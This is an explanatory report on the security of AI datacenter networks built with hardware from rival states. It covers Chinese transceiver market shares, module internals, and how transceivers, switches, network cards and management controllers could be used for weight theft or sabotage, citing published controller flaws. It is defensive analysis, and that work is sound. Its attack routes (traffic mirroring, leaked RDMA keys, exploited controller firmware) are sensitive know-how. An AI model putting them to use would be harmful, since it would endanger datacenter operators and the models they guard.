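# Can secure AI datacenters trust networking hardware built by strategic rivals?

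## What is an AI datacenter's network made of, and who makes it?

An AI datacenter runs many thousands of processors together to train AI models or answer users' requests. The processors sit in servers, and a network of switches and optical fibre connects the servers so closely that they behave almost like one computer. Much of the network's hardware comes from abroad. Companies in China make most of the world's optical transceivers, the small plug-in modules that turn electrical signals into light and back. The American cloud companies that build the largest AI datacenters buy these modules in huge numbers.

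China is also the United States' main strategic rival, meaning a state that competes with the datacenter's home state and could direct or infiltrate its own manufacturers. So signals between two American servers routinely pass through parts made by a rival's companies. Governments have worried about this in telephone networks for years. It became a trade policy issue for AI in August 2026, when the press reported that the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) was drafting a ban on new Chinese transceiver models. The commission had announced no such measure by September, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *FCC's Next Move on Supply Chain Security* (2026).

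### One block of data, from processor to processor

Training a large model takes too much arithmetic for one processor to finish in a useful time, so operators split the work across thousands. Each processor works through its own slice of the training data, calculates how the model's internal numbers should change, and shares the result with others over the network before the next round begins.

The network starts on a server board, the large circuit board that carries the processors and their memory. The board also carries a management controller, a small separate computer that lets staff restart or repair the server remotely. A single board therefore holds several sets of firmware, the software stored in a hardware part that runs beneath the operating system. One set starts the server, another runs the management controller, and the AI processors have their own. In an interview, *Sella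 Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), the security researcher Sella Nevo said that AI processors' firmware usually goes unaudited, unlike a lot of other firmware.

The block moves from the processor to a network card, which cuts it into packets and puts an address on each. Cards in AI clusters commonly copy data directly from one server's memory into another's without involving the operating system. This saves time but requires considerable trust in the card's firmware.

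The card passes the packets, as electrical signals, to an optical transceiver in a socket at its edge. A typical transceiver contains lasers, light detectors, a signal-processing chip that cleans up the signal, and a small controller. The controller's firmware reports readings such as temperature and light level to the equipment around it. Light then travels down the fibre, a strand of glass with no electronics or firmware. At the far end, a second transceiver turns the light back into electrical signals and feeds them to a switch, which reads each packet's address and forwards the packet through the right port. A specialised chip does the forwarding, and an ordinary small computer in the same box, with its own operating system and firmware, controls the chip.

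The packets leave the switch through a third transceiver, cross another fibre, and reach a fourth transceiver on the second server's network card, which writes them into memory for the second processor. That's four transceivers for a trip through one switch. In a larger cluster, where a packet may climb through two layers of switches and come back down, an all-optical route has three switches and eight transceivers. (Links within a rack often run over copper, which needs no light.)

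*Impact of optical component shortages & bottlenecks explained + Hyperscaler's CAPEX* (IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog, 2026) describes two designs that are starting to change this arrangement. Linear pluggable optics omit the signal-processing chip from the module and leave its work to the switch or network card. Co-packaged optics move the light-making part out of the plug-in module and place it beside the switch's main chip. Co-packaging matters for trust because staff can swap a suspect plug-in module in about two minutes, while a suspect co-packaged part requires replacing a board or the whole switch.

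All of this happens on the back-end network, which links processors to one another. A separate front-end network connects the servers to storage, staff and customers. Dell'Oro Group (2026), a market research firm, found that sales of switches for AI back-end networks overtook front-end sales for the first time in the second quarter of 2026. But the front end still matters for security, because stolen data would normally have to cross it, or take another route out, before anyone could use it.

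### What there is to protect

The most valuable thing in the building is the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. RAND (2024), the American research organisation, gives reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while producing a thousand tokens (about 750 words) with the finished model costs less than half a cent. Anyone who copies the weights avoids the cost of training and escapes the developer's monitoring, and Nevo points out that they can also train away the model's built-in refusals.

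Research secrets are the model's architecture, the training methods and the code. They are harder to guard than the weights in one respect. RAND notes that an architecture contains much less information than the weights, and that many more people need to know it. A limit on outgoing traffic that would delay the theft of terabytes of weights for months might not slow down someone who wants a few pages of notes.

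Security also means protecting the correctness of training and keeping the cluster running. Someone who can alter data in transit might spoil a model or skew it without anyone noticing, and a stopped cluster costs its owner money every hour. RAND's study deliberately left both out. It counts 38 ways to steal weights, and its security levels measure protection against theft, so a site could score well on them and still be open to sabotage.

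### Compromise is one danger, cut-off another

A rival could compromise a part by changing its hardware. A hardware implant is a malicious component added to a board or module, while a hardware Trojan is a malicious change to the circuitry inside a chip. Both require access to the design, the factory or the shipment, and software updates can't remove them.

A firmware compromise is malicious code, or a weakness left on purpose, in a part's firmware. It can be present when the part is delivered or arrive years later in an update, and the part looks physically identical to a clean one. Accidental flaws matter too. Nevo describes a Chinese regulation that requires organisations with any footprint in China to report the security flaws they find to the government, which he says passes them to its offensive hacking units. If he's right, a rival state can exploit an honest supplier's bugs without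 asking the supplier to plant anything.

A side channel leaks information through a physical or timing effect, such as radio emission, power use or the pattern of traffic. Nevo gives an old example from cryptography, in which a chip uses a different amount of power to multiply two numbers than to square one, so someone who tracks its power use can work out a secret key. Side channels can exist without tampering, although tampering could make them worse.

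The risk that a rival supplier cuts off supply is largely separate from the risk that its hardware is compromised, though people often confuse the two. In the argument over the FCC's draft, Reuters reported that officials wanted to avoid another Huawei, the Chinese company whose equipment ended up deep inside American telephone networks. The market research firm Cignal AI responded that transceivers have no outside management connection and cannot store or analyse traffic, and concluded, "There is no bona fide security risk." That is an analyst's opinion, and it concerns compromise. Another research firm, TrendForce, in *China Accounts for 56% of Global Optical Module Manufacturing* (2026), read the same draft as an attempt to reduce dependence on Chinese supply. Both could be right. Cignal AI itself thinks Beijing could retaliate by cutting off key materials and components, and that Washington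 could do little in response.

Supply cut-offs and compromised hardware have few remedies in common. Encrypting traffic doesn't help if a supplier stops shipping. A stockpile of spare modules gets an operator through an embargo, but if the firmware is compromised, the spares have it too. A cut-off mostly hurts the next datacenter, since installed modules keep working until they fail, whereas a compromise endangers the datacenter that's already running.

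### Who would go to the trouble

Tampering with a component at the factory is slow and expensive, and most criminals would rather steal a password. Whether an operator should worry about factory tampering depends on who the attacker is. The usual standard for judging this is RAND's five security levels (SL1 to SL5), each of which includes all the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attack the system should stop | Examples of what RAND asks on hardware and suppliers |
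|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted mass attacks | Modern devices with a root of trust, the piece of hardware on which later checks depend |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | A review of each supplier's security |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, insiders | Security-minded sourcing; suppliers about as secure as the buyer |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups, which can run over 100 a year | Source-code audits and validation for hardware |
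| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states, a handful in total | Hardware only from in-house or "an extremely reliable source"; formal verification of key components |

Supply-chain attacks become a realistic worry towards the top of this table for two reasons. First, states reuse their attack tools, so, as RAND points out, one more operation costs much less than starting from nothing. A state whose own companies make the part saves even more, because it may not need to break into the factory. Second, an SL5 site will have closed the easier routes. It keeps its weights on a completely isolated network, watches everyone who enters, and tries to find unknown software flaws before attackers do, but equipment still arrives every week.

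How likely such an attack is remains a matter of judgement. RAND interviewed 32 experts, whose views varied widely on supply-chain attacks and on what SL4 and SL5 require. Some thought SL3 measures would be enough against anybody, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top state operation. RAND concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5, and a draft standard for it has since appeared.

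Read strictly, RAND's supplier rule would bar a rival's transceivers from an SL5 datacenter. That is a demanding requirement, because rivals make many of the transceivers available.

### Who makes the parts

Transceiver sales have risen sharply. TrendForce (2026) projected that world shipments would grow from 26.5 million in 2023 to over 92 million in 2026. Cignal AI's *Datacom Optical Component Revenue Doubles to $7.7 Billion in 1Q26* (2026) counted almost 20 million transceivers with speeds of 400 gigabits a second or faster in the first quarter of 2026.

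Innolight, a Chinese company, is the largest maker by a wide margin. Cignal AI ranks Eoptolink, also Chinese, second. Published figures for the Chinese share range from 27% to two thirds. Counterpoint Research's *Innolight, Coherent, Lumentum* (2026) gives both the lowest and the highest figure, and most of the discrepancy arises because the figures measure different things.

| Figure | Whose | What it counts |
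|---|---|---|
| About 27% | Counterpoint Research | Innolight alone, share of revenue, 2025 |
| 34% | Cignal AI | Innolight alone, share of revenue, first quarter of 2026 |
| About 60% | Counterpoint Research and Cignal AI | All Chinese makers, share of revenue |
| Nearly two thirds | Counterpoint Research | All Chinese makers, share of units |
| About 56% | TrendForce | All Chinese makers, share of contract manufacturing capacity, 2026 estimate |

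The two Innolight figures describe different periods. Cignal AI's *Datacom Optical Component Revenue Surpasses $19B in 2025* (2026) puts Innolight's 2025 datacom revenue at more than $5 billion, roughly 26% of the market and close to Counterpoint's 27%. Innolight then grew faster than the market. Chinese modules make up two thirds of units but 60% of revenue, so the average Chinese module sells for about three quarters of the price of a non-Chinese one.

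TrendForce's 56% measures the capacity to make modules, whether or not anyone buys them. Three companies that sell mainly to North America (Innolight, Eoptolink and Cambridge Industries Group) hold 46 of those 56 points. But Martindale (2026), in *FCC proposes import ban on Chinese optical transceivers*, reported the figure in a headline as "56% global market share". Stanciuc (2026), in *FCC optics ban would hit US hyperscalers, Counterpoint says*, similarly shortened Counterpoint's unit figure to two thirds of "global supply". Units are probably the best measure of the risk of compromise, because each module has to be trusted separately, while capacity matters more for the risk of being cut off.

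North American companies, by contrast, lead the market for datacenter switches. According to IDC's *NVIDIA Becomes #1 in Datacenter Ethernet Switching* (2026), the American companies NVIDIA and Arista took 21.5% and 20.7% of first-quarter 2026 revenue from datacenter switches that use Ethernet, the most common networking standard. China's Huawei had 5.8% of the wider Ethernet switch market, which includes offices and campuses. For the second quarter, Dell'Oro Group ranked Celestica, a Canadian manufacturer, first in the back-end Ethernet switches used inside AI clusters, closely followed by NVIDIA, then Arista and Cisco. It estimated that Celestica and NVIDIA together had half of that market in 2025. An American operator can fill a datacenter with switches from North American brands without much trouble, but the transceivers plugged into them may well be Chinese.

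Public data on who makes server boards is poor because market trackers count sales by the company that sells the finished server, which often didn't make the board. Stolarski, Seminara and Fernandez (2026), in *Worldwide Server Market Revenue Hits Record $166.3 Billion*, attribute 53.9% of second-quarter revenue to "ODM Direct", a label for contract manufacturers, many of them Taiwanese, that build unbranded servers to a cloud company's order. Dell had 13.4%, Supermicro 6.1%, Lenovo 5.1%, Hewlett Packard Enterprise 3.5% and IEIT Systems 2.4%. Lenovo and IEIT are Chinese, so Chinese brands account for about 7.5%, but that figure is little help in working out where the boards in the other companies' servers come from.

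### How Chinese is a Chinese module?

Chinese optical modules contain less Chinese technology than the label suggests, and Western ones contain more. Counterpoint Research reports that the Chinese module makers Innolight and Eoptolink buy their signal-processing chips from the American firms Broadcom and Marvell, and their lasers and optical chips from Lumentum and Coherent in the United States and Mitsubishi Electric in Japan. Final assembly of modules for American customers often takes place in Thailand. TrendForce estimates that Chinese firms had only about 16% of world capacity for the scarcest laser types in 2025 and should reach nearly 28% by 2028.

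Coherent, the American rival that Counterpoint ranks second, manufactures partly in China, and Cignal AI notes that China also supplies much of the world's packaging, substrates and passive components. Innolight uses the brand TeraHop for its non-Chinese business. Cignal AI asks whether a TeraHop module assembled in Malaysia with a Marvell chip and Lumentum optics is Chinese, and what happens if Cisco puts its own label on an Innolight module.

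There's no single right answer, because the two dangers depend on different parts of the product. The risk of a cut-off depends on which country controls the inputs that nobody else can supply quickly. A module from an American brand is therefore at risk if its laser needs Chinese indium phosphide, the crystal that high-speed lasers are grown on. An American signal chip somewhat reduces the risk of a compromise, but the company that writes the controller's firmware and handles the module last matters at least as much. For an Innolight module, that company is normally Innolight, wherever the factory is. TrendForce expects American regulators and cloud companies to take a similar view. It warns that moving final assembly abroad may not be enough, and that Chinese makers will also need traceable parts and independent firmware and testing.

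Many buyers couldn't trace such a history today. In *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2026), Plexal and GCSCC surveyed participants in a British workshop, and 78% said their organisation had limited or partial sight of its AI supply chain, which includes everything from embedded firmware and servers to software. Only 18 people answered, from industries as different as finance and logistics, so the figure is only a rough guide to the companies that run the largest clusters.

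## What could a tampered optical transceiver do?

Most buyers can't fully trace a module's parts and firmware, so it matters how much harm a tampered module could do. That depends on what is inside it and what it connects to.

### Inside an 800-gigabit module

The 800-gigabit modules that Cisco (2026) sells for AI networks are under 12 centimetres long, weigh at most 100 grams and typically draw 13 or 14 watts. One end plugs into a switch or network card, called the host, and the fibre plugs into the other.

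A common transceiver design splits traffic into eight lanes of 100 gigabits a second. To send data, the host feeds eight electrical signals into the signal-processing chip, which corrects distortion from the circuit board. A driver strengthens the signals, which then vary the brightness of laser light. Each pulse has one of four brightness levels, so it carries two bits. To receive data, light detectors turn incoming pulses into weak currents, an amplifier boosts them, and the same chip cleans them up for the host. Credo, which makes such chips, shows this layout in the product brief for its Lark 800.

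Cisco's modules leave error correction to the host, so a standard module has no need to work out where one packet ends and the next begins. The data sheet allows up to 2.4 wrong bits in every 10,000 before correction, which is nearly 200 million a second at full speed. Links normally have fewer errors than that, but some are routine.

The module's small controller doesn't handle the traffic on this path. In the module described in NVIDIA's *OSFP Pin Description*, it monitors supply voltage, laser current, temperature and light levels. Switch software reads these figures, and staff can view them remotely. The module can also generate test patterns and loop a signal back to its sender, which helps technicians find a bad link.

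The host manages the module over a separate, much slower connection (two wires, in NVIDIA's case). OIF, an industry group for optical networking, publishes the standard for it, the Common Management Interface Specification. The host can access 256 bytes of the module's memory at a time and can switch half of them between pages. It reads status from some addresses and writes settings to others. The host starts nearly all exchanges, though the module can raise an alert, for instance when the incoming light disappears. The host can also load new firmware, and Cisco's modules accept such updates in the field.

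A standard module has three connections besides its power supply: the data lanes to its host, the fibre to the module at the far end, and the management wires. It has no radio and no network address of its own.

### What each side claims

In July 2026, the FCC extended its equipment rules to components inside other companies' devices. Its order, *Protecting Against National Security Threats to the Communications Supply Chain* (2026), quotes several people who want transceivers treated as a threat. David Feith and Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, listed them among the parts that could leave Americans "vulnerable to remote access, data collection, and exploitation", and considered the risk especially high in datacenters. Chris McGuire, a policy analyst, argued that every logic-bearing component (one that processes data or runs code) runs its own firmware beneath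 the operating system, where a compromise is more powerful and harder to detect. Divyansh Kaushik of the advisory firm Beacon Global Strategies told Reuters that transceivers "definitely pose a risk", according to Tom's Hardware's *US mulling ban on key Chinese networking tech* (2026).

People who work with the equipment tend to be less worried. *With FCC ban on new Chinese-made optical transceivers for DCs likely* (Schuman, 2026) quotes Aman Mahapatra, a technology consultant, who called a transceiver "a comparatively dumb device" and the near-term espionage risk from the Chinese modules now on sale "thin". He thought security chiefs would be "responding to headlines rather than risk" if they moved money to this threat from those involving software suppliers and stolen identities. Fierce Network's *Proposed U.S. ban on Chinese optical transceivers threatens AI data center boom* also describes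 stealing data through a transceiver as not very easy. Two unnamed equipment vendors told Fierce that they suspected Washington's real aim was to remove a chokepoint. Both expected a ban to hurt the datacenter buildout, so they have a stake in how the threat is judged.

McGuire's argument describes some parts well, but not transceivers. A server's management controller has deep access to the machine, while a transceiver module's firmware runs on its own separate controller, and the host's operating system depends on it only for a working link. The FCC allows for this distinction, writing that the danger depends on a component's "function, privileges, and integration into the device".

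An anonymous investor who writes as Irrational Analysis, in *[Market Memo] Orange Man Attempted Chinese Transceiver Ban*, gives the most detailed case against the idea that a module could infect its host. The investor argues that malicious code would have to get through a small set of memory addresses while the host carried out routine operations, and thinks only a very badly run datacenter would let that happen. The investor owns semiconductor investments, but the point about the narrow management interface is consistent with OIF's standard. The argument assumes that the host's software safely handles whatever it reads from the module.

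The same memo also relies on the standard's authentication feature, but this argument is weaker. The host sends the module a random challenge, and the module signs it with a secret key to prove that it matches its certificate. This can expose a counterfeit, but not a module that its real manufacturer tampered with, because that manufacturer can supply a valid key and certificate. Support also varies by module, and each module reports whether it has the feature.

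### Reading the traffic

All traffic on a link passes through the module, but a standard module has no means of interpreting it. The signal-processing chip, which in leading Chinese modules comes from an American company, restores the shape of the signal. The controller, which the module maker programs, manages temperatures and light levels.

Cignal AI's claim that transceivers cannot store or analyse traffic is true of these ordinary modules, but not of everything that can fit inside the casing. The blogger benjojo (2022), in *Ghost in the ethernet optic*, bought a module from a Russian company, Plumspace, for about $150 and found a small Linux computer inside, with half a gigabyte of working memory and about two gigabytes of usable storage. Plumspace openly sold the module as able to copy packets bound for chosen ports to the internal computer, and offered a more expensive software package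 that could forward selected copies to another machine.

*FlexSFP* (Tulumello, Rivitti and colleagues, 2025) has since proposed a faster programmable module for filtering, labelling and monitoring traffic. The prototype uses the SFP+ format and runs at 10 gigabits a second. A simple program that rewrites network addresses used 16% of its logic units, leaving most of them free. The module was designed for useful purposes, such as adding a firewall to an old switch, but it shows that a plug-in module can inspect and change packets in transit while staying within the 1 to 3 watts that ordinary modules of that class use.

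Both examples are far slower than the links in an AI cluster. Benjojo's module carried one gigabit a second, and its internal computer could handle only about an eighth of that. At 800 gigabits a second, its two gigabytes of storage would fill in a fiftieth of a second. Copying only selected packets would need less storage, but the module would still have to reassemble packets from eight lanes at 80 times the speed of the FlexSFP prototype, inside a casing that is already hard to cool. Tulumello and colleagues left the power and heat limits of larger modules to future work. Benjojo's module was also much longer than a standard one, and its casing reached 55 to 60°C, so it would not have passed for a normal part. A state with its own chip designers could do much better than a $150 module, but we can only guess how much better.

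The data a module could read would also depend on its place in the network. During training, a back-end link mostly carries intermediate results and updates from one part of the work. Complete weights are more likely to cross the network when servers load a model from storage or save a copy. If the operator encrypts traffic before it reaches the module, any data the module copies is useless without the key. Irrational Analysis states that servers encrypt all data at each end, but gives no evidence that every operator does so on every link.

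### Getting it out of the building

Even if a tampered module collected valuable data, that data would still be inside the datacenter, which is the biggest weakness in the case for transceiver espionage.

The module's fibre normally leads to another module in the same building. Its data lanes and management wires lead to the host, which starts nearly all exchanges over the management wires. To get stolen data out, the module would have to send it as network traffic, through switches and past whatever guards the datacenter's boundary. The copies that Plumspace's module forwards are ordinary packets, so a network's owner can look for them and block them. On a back-end network with no route to the internet, the copies could not get out without help from a device with better access, such as a compromised switch.

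In the FCC's order, Feith and Sobolik refer to remote access and data collection, and the commission itself lists "exfiltration" among the things that compromised components may enable. These warnings are reasonable for a home router, which faces the internet. But neither the commission nor the commenters it quotes explains how an attacker would reach a transceiver deep inside a cluster or get data out through it.

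Modules on links between sites are a partial exception, because their light normally leaves the building. But a spy who can reach that fibre could tap it without a tampered module, and encrypting the link defends against both attacks.

A tampered module might also leak data by radio, bypassing the network. *Reflecthernet* (2026) reports laboratory work in which researchers altered a copper network cable and recovered nearly all its traffic by radio from three metres away in an office. Stronger transmission extended the range. This is the closest published experiment to a tampered module, but the cable carried only 100 megabits a second, one eight-thousandth of the speed of an 800-gigabit module, and optical fibre carries no electrical signal to pick up. The method also required radio equipment close to the target, which an attacker would have to get past the guards in a guarded datacenter.

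Research secrets and encryption keys are far smaller than model weights, so a slow or unreliable route might be enough to leak them. The lack of an easy path out may therefore not fully protect them, although the module would have to recognise the few valuable kilobytes in the enormous volume of traffic passing through it.

There is no publicly known case of anyone altering a pluggable optical module to spy on or sabotage a datacenter. Schuman's article describes the concern as valid but "hypothetical at the moment". The technical works the FCC cites to support its reasoning deal with chips, phone modems and computer firmware, and none of their titles mentions optical modules. The lack of a known case is only mildly reassuring, because a state that had succeeded would have strong reason to keep it secret.

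### Slowing or cutting links

Sabotage requires much less than stealing data. The module controls the laser, so it can stop the light, weaken it or distort the signal without reading any packets or having a way to send data out. Encrypting the link doesn't make this any harder.

A faulty link that stays up is more troublesome than a dead one, which is easy to spot and quick to fix. If errors exceed what the host can correct, it discards the damaged packets and the sender has to resend them. During training, one slow link can leave many processors waiting.

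The FCC's case is strongest on disruption. CTIA, the trade association for the American wireless industry, wanted the component rule to cover only parts that can redirect traffic or let someone see it. The commission refused, arguing that compromised logic can lie dormant for years and then disrupt communications without reading any user data. This argument fits a transceiver far better than the espionage argument does. Mahapatra's conclusion covers only near-term espionage.

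Irina Tsukerman, a geopolitical analyst whom Schuman also quotes, lists mostly disruptive harms: compromised firmware updates, falsified diagnostic readings, delayed replacements and interference "during periods of heightened political tension". False readings would be a problem because staff rely on the module's own reports to judge its health. However, the host and the equipment at the other end keep their own error counts, so a module that reported perfect health on a failing link would look odd.

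Sabotage is harder to carry out on a chosen day than at an arbitrary time. The FCC writes that logic-bearing components can respond to remote signals and activate dormant code, but an outside signal would first have to reach them on an isolated network. One failed module does little damage, so an attacker would need many to fail at around the same time to stop a cluster. That would be a serious problem if the spares came from the same maker and that maker had stopped shipping.

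To spoil a model by altering data without stopping its training, the module would have to read and rewrite packets at full speed, and its changes would have to pass the network's error checks. The obstacles to reading traffic therefore apply too.

### Would anyone notice?

Large clusters break down often. Meta's 2024 paper *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports 419 unexpected interruptions during 54 days of training on about 16,000 processors, or roughly one every three hours. Meta attributed 35 of them (8.4%) to network switches and cables, and another seven to network cards. The paper doesn't count transceiver faults separately.

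At that rate, a network fault stopped training about every day and a half, with no sabotage involved. Staff had to intervene substantially only three times in the 54 days. Software handled the other faults, so nobody had a reason to investigate most of them in depth. The count also excludes faults too mild to interrupt the run, which would probably include a slightly degraded link.

Those numbers are now two years old, and clusters have grown. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *China's Hidden Point of Leverage* (2026), a single cluster of NVIDIA's GB200 processors has nearly 18,500 transceivers, and a typical AI datacenter has millions. If just 1% of transceivers failed each year (an illustrative rate, not a measured one), the cluster would lose one about every two days, and a datacenter with a million would lose 27 a day. A few extra failures would go unnoticed, and technicians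 would replace the transceivers without investigating.

A few extra module failures would also achieve very little for an attacker. Causing more damage would make the failures easier to notice, especially if they affected only one maker's modules. An operator could spot that pattern by buying from several makers and recording which modules fail. Even then, a higher failure rate in one brand looks very much like poor quality control, and proving sabotage would require taking the modules apart.

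## What could a compromised switch or server board do?

Other parts of a datacenter's network can do far more than a transceiver. A switch must read each packet's address to forward it, a network card writes directly into a server's memory, and a management controller can turn a server off and replace its software. An attacker who takes over one of these parts gains its abilities without having to fit extra hardware into the casing.

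### The switch

A switch's forwarding chip with 64 ports of 800 gigabits a second can move more than 51 terabits a second. Staff log in over a network to the control processor beside it, which programs the chip with the port that leads to each address.

A switch's control processor is much too slow to read all the traffic passing through the forwarding chip, but whoever controls the processor can reconfigure the chip. Datacenter switches can generally copy traffic from one port to another, a feature engineers use to find faults. They can also change a route or shut a port. Malicious code in the switch's operating system can therefore use the copying feature to spy, while a transceiver would need special hardware to do the same. A hardware Trojan in the forwarding chip could have similar effects.

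As with a transceiver, what the attacker would see depends on where the switch sits and what the cluster is doing. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) studies theft from clusters that answer users' requests. Large models there can span several racks, and the network between racks carries pieces of the model along with activations, the intermediate results of its calculations. Each server loads its share of the weights when the service starts, then keeps them unchanged in its AI processors' memory, possibly for millions of requests. Complete weights would therefore pass through a switch between storage and the servers mainly during loading. A developer who rents capacity also has to trust switches that somebody else chose. *CloakLM* notes that the cloud provider runs the switches in a rented datacenter, and that several customers' traffic may share them.

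If traffic were encrypted, a compromised switch could observe only addresses, packet sizes and timing. However, AI clusters depend on remote direct memory access (RDMA), which copies data directly between servers' memories and bypasses the operating system and the usual software encryption. *The Computer System Trail* (2026) cites the lack of encryption as a reason RDMA may have to stay inside a single cluster. Many RDMA network cards can now encrypt data themselves, with methods such as Google's PSP, so an operator can use them to hide the data from every switch on the way.

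But encryption can't stop a switch from delaying traffic and leaving processors idle, as a slow link does. A switch could also reorder packets, and *RDMACell* (2026) explains that a receiving card treats out-of-order packets as lost and has them sent again. *SHIFT* (2025) describes how a single network anomaly can abort a whole training run, and proposes moving the affected traffic to a backup card in the same server until the network recovers or the job saves its progress. This helps against a bad switch only if the backup card connects to a different one. A compromised switch could slow every server attached to it, whereas a transceiver affects one link. But the switch would be easier to find, because the trouble would continue after staff had replaced the cables and transceivers.

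On an unencrypted network, a compromised switch could also change the results that processors exchange. *RoCE BALBOA* (2025) calls the protections built into RDMA over Ethernet insufficient and cites earlier work in which researchers easily hijacked existing connections. Encryption that also authenticates each packet would let the receiver reject altered ones.

Sabotage of this kind would suit some attackers better than theft. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025) notes that attackers may want to slow an AI system or make it less accurate. *AI Integrity* (2026) considers a more ambitious attack, in which someone replaces a developer's weights with a poisoned version, and recommends checksums and digitally signed checkpoints (saved copies of the model) as the most promising defence. Signatures would expose a checkpoint that a switch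 had altered on its way between servers. They wouldn't help if the switch had corrupted the training results earlier, because the developer would then sign the damaged model. Spoiling a training run this way looks much easier than giving the model a chosen bias, which would require the attacker to know which of the numbers passing through the switch to change, and by how much.

A switch's position in the network determines whether it can send data out. Front-end switches already lie on the route to the outside, much like the routers that state hackers have repeatedly broken into. Traffic through a back-end switch may have no such route, but staff normally reach the switch's control processor through a management network. If that network connects to the outside, a compromised switch could use it to send data out.

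### The network card

Some network cards are powerful computers. *Communication Offloading on SmartNIC DPUs* (2026) examines NVIDIA's BlueField-3, which has its own general-purpose processor cores and 32 gigabytes of memory, 64 times the working memory of the Linux module that benjojo took apart. Simpler cards run only firmware. Both kinds can usually read and write the server's main memory without involving its main processor, and some can put data straight into the processor's cache, the small, fast memory it checks first.

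This speed creates a security risk, because the card bypasses the operating system, which enforces most of a server's access rules. RDMA has its own access control instead. As *An RDMA-First Object Storage System with SmartNIC Offload* (2025) explains, a server issues a key for a region of its memory, and any machine with that key and the right address can read or write the region. If a key leaks, an attacker could copy data at high speed without the server's software detecting it.

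Those keys protect only against other machines on the network, and only if the card isn't compromised, since the card checks them. The important barrier against a compromised card is the IOMMU, a unit in the server's own processor that restricts each device to the memory assigned to it. If the operator configures it poorly, the card may be able to reach the rest of the server's memory. Even a well-configured IOMMU has to let the card read whatever it's supposed to send, which at various times includes weights, checkpoints and training results.

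Encrypting data on the card hides it from the switches, but the card sees the data before encrypting it, so the operator must trust the card instead of the switches. Protecting the data from the card as well requires encrypting it before it reaches the card.

Confidential computing offers partial protection by having the hardware seal a program and its data off from the rest of the machine. In NVIDIA's version, Jain and colleagues explain, the main processor and the AI processors encrypt what they send each other. They estimate that this adds roughly 10 to 20% more delay, and say that most models answer requests without it today. Weights still sit unencrypted in the AI processors' memory, behind access controls, and a single machine outside the sealed zone breaks the chain of protection. Jain and colleagues have some reason to stress these limits, since they are promoting their own defence,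 which scrambles the layout of weights in memory. But a delay of that size would still matter to anyone running a busy service.

A hostile card could also hold up a training job by dropping or delaying its server's traffic. It could send stolen data as packets without reporting them to the server's software, though those packets would face the same defenses at the datacenter's boundary as packets from a hostile transceiver. A front-end card starts with a better chance of getting data out than a back-end card.

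Smart network cards (SmartNICs) can also make a server safer. *An RDMA-First Object Storage System with SmartNIC Offload* suggests moving the network software from the server to a BlueField-3 card, where the software could give each customer separate, short-lived keys. An intruder on the server would then have less to attack. But this gives the card more authority, so its origin matters more.

### The management controller

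The management controller handles less of the data than the switch or the card, but it has the most control over the machine. TechSpot reports that nearly every business server has one, with its own operating system and network address, and that administrators can use it to reinstall the server's operating system even when the server is off. In a 2023 press release from the US National Security Agency (NSA), the agency's Neal Ziring said that attackers could use the controller's firmware "to remotely control a critical server while bypassing traditional security tools".

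In normal use a controller sees little of value to a thief. It reads sensors and logs, watches the firmware that starts the server, and gives staff a remote console, according to iTnews' *CISA, NSA urge companies to harden up their BMC firmware*. The data on the fast network cards doesn't pass through it. But an attacker who can use it to replace the server's operating system or start-up firmware can make the server read out the weights it holds. Jain and colleagues concede that an attacker with full control of the server's firmware could defeat their scrambling method and any other defence that relies only on software to rearrange memory.

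Sabotage is even simpler, because the controller is designed to turn servers off. It's also hard to contain if one attack can reach many controllers. NVIDIA's security researchers report in *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* that they found 18 vulnerabilities in controller firmware used in datacenters and wrote nine working exploits. They warn that a compromised controller can give attackers lasting, hidden access to a whole fleet.

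Unlike a transceiver, the controller also has its own network connection. Operators usually keep this management network separate from the one that carries data, but a compromised controller could act as a bridge between the management network and the server. At one gigabit a second, a common speed for management ports, sending a terabyte takes a little over two hours. Only restrictions on the management network would prevent such a transfer.

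### Flaws that researchers have published

The best public evidence about these parts comes from accidental flaws in controller firmware. The most serious recent case was CVE-2024-54085, a flaw in MegaRAC, the controller firmware made by the American company AMI. The security company Eclypsium disclosed it in March 2025, and The Hacker News (2025) reported a severity score of 10, the maximum. An attacker who could reach the controller's management interface could get in without valid credentials, take control of the server, alter its firmware or leave it unable to start.

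SecurityWeek's *Critical AMI BMC Vulnerability Exposes Servers to Disruption, Takeover* adds that the attacker could physically damage a server by changing its voltage settings. Eclypsium also warned that one attacker might force every controller on the same section of a network to restart repeatedly, with no way for staff to stop it. It found more than 1,000 potentially vulnerable controllers reachable directly from the internet, and expected many more to be open to attackers already inside a company's network.

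In June 2025 the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, added the flaw to its list of flaws that attackers are known to exploit (CISA, 2025). It was the first management-controller flaw on the list, according to Eclypsium's *A Historic First*. CISA's alert doesn't name the attackers or their victims, so it doesn't show that anyone has used the flaw against an AI datacenter. NIST's *CVE-2024-54085* records the official instruction to apply the maker's fix or stop using the product by 16 July. AMI had a fix ready when Eclypsium disclosed the flaw, but each server maker had to pass it on to its customers.

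Supermicro, another American company and a major supplier of AI servers, had a flaw in how its controllers check that new firmware is genuine before installing it. Supermicro repaired the flaw in January 2025, but Ivanov (2025), in *Broken Trust*, reported that researchers at the security company Binarly had found a way around the repair and a similar flaw in other Supermicro products. Either one could make a controller accept altered firmware as genuine, and one of them defeated a check by the board's root of trust, the hardware on which later checks depend.

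The Hacker News gives these two flaws medium severity scores, 6.6 and 6.4. MITRE's *Supermicro BMC firmware update validation bypass* (2025), the official record of one of them, includes CISA's assessment that there was no known exploitation, but that a successful attack would have "total" technical impact. That impact matters more to an AI datacenter than the score, because an intruder who gets altered firmware past the check could stay in the server after staff have wiped its disks.

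The findings from 2026 suggest that the problem is general. At the Black Hat security conference in August, HD Moore of the security company runZero presented more than a dozen new controller flaws. He had also scanned for controllers that were open to attack, and TechSpot reports the results:

| Where Moore looked | Controllers found | Share with a critical flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Public internet | More than 86,000 | 54% |
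| Inside company networks | 126,761 | Nearly 29% |

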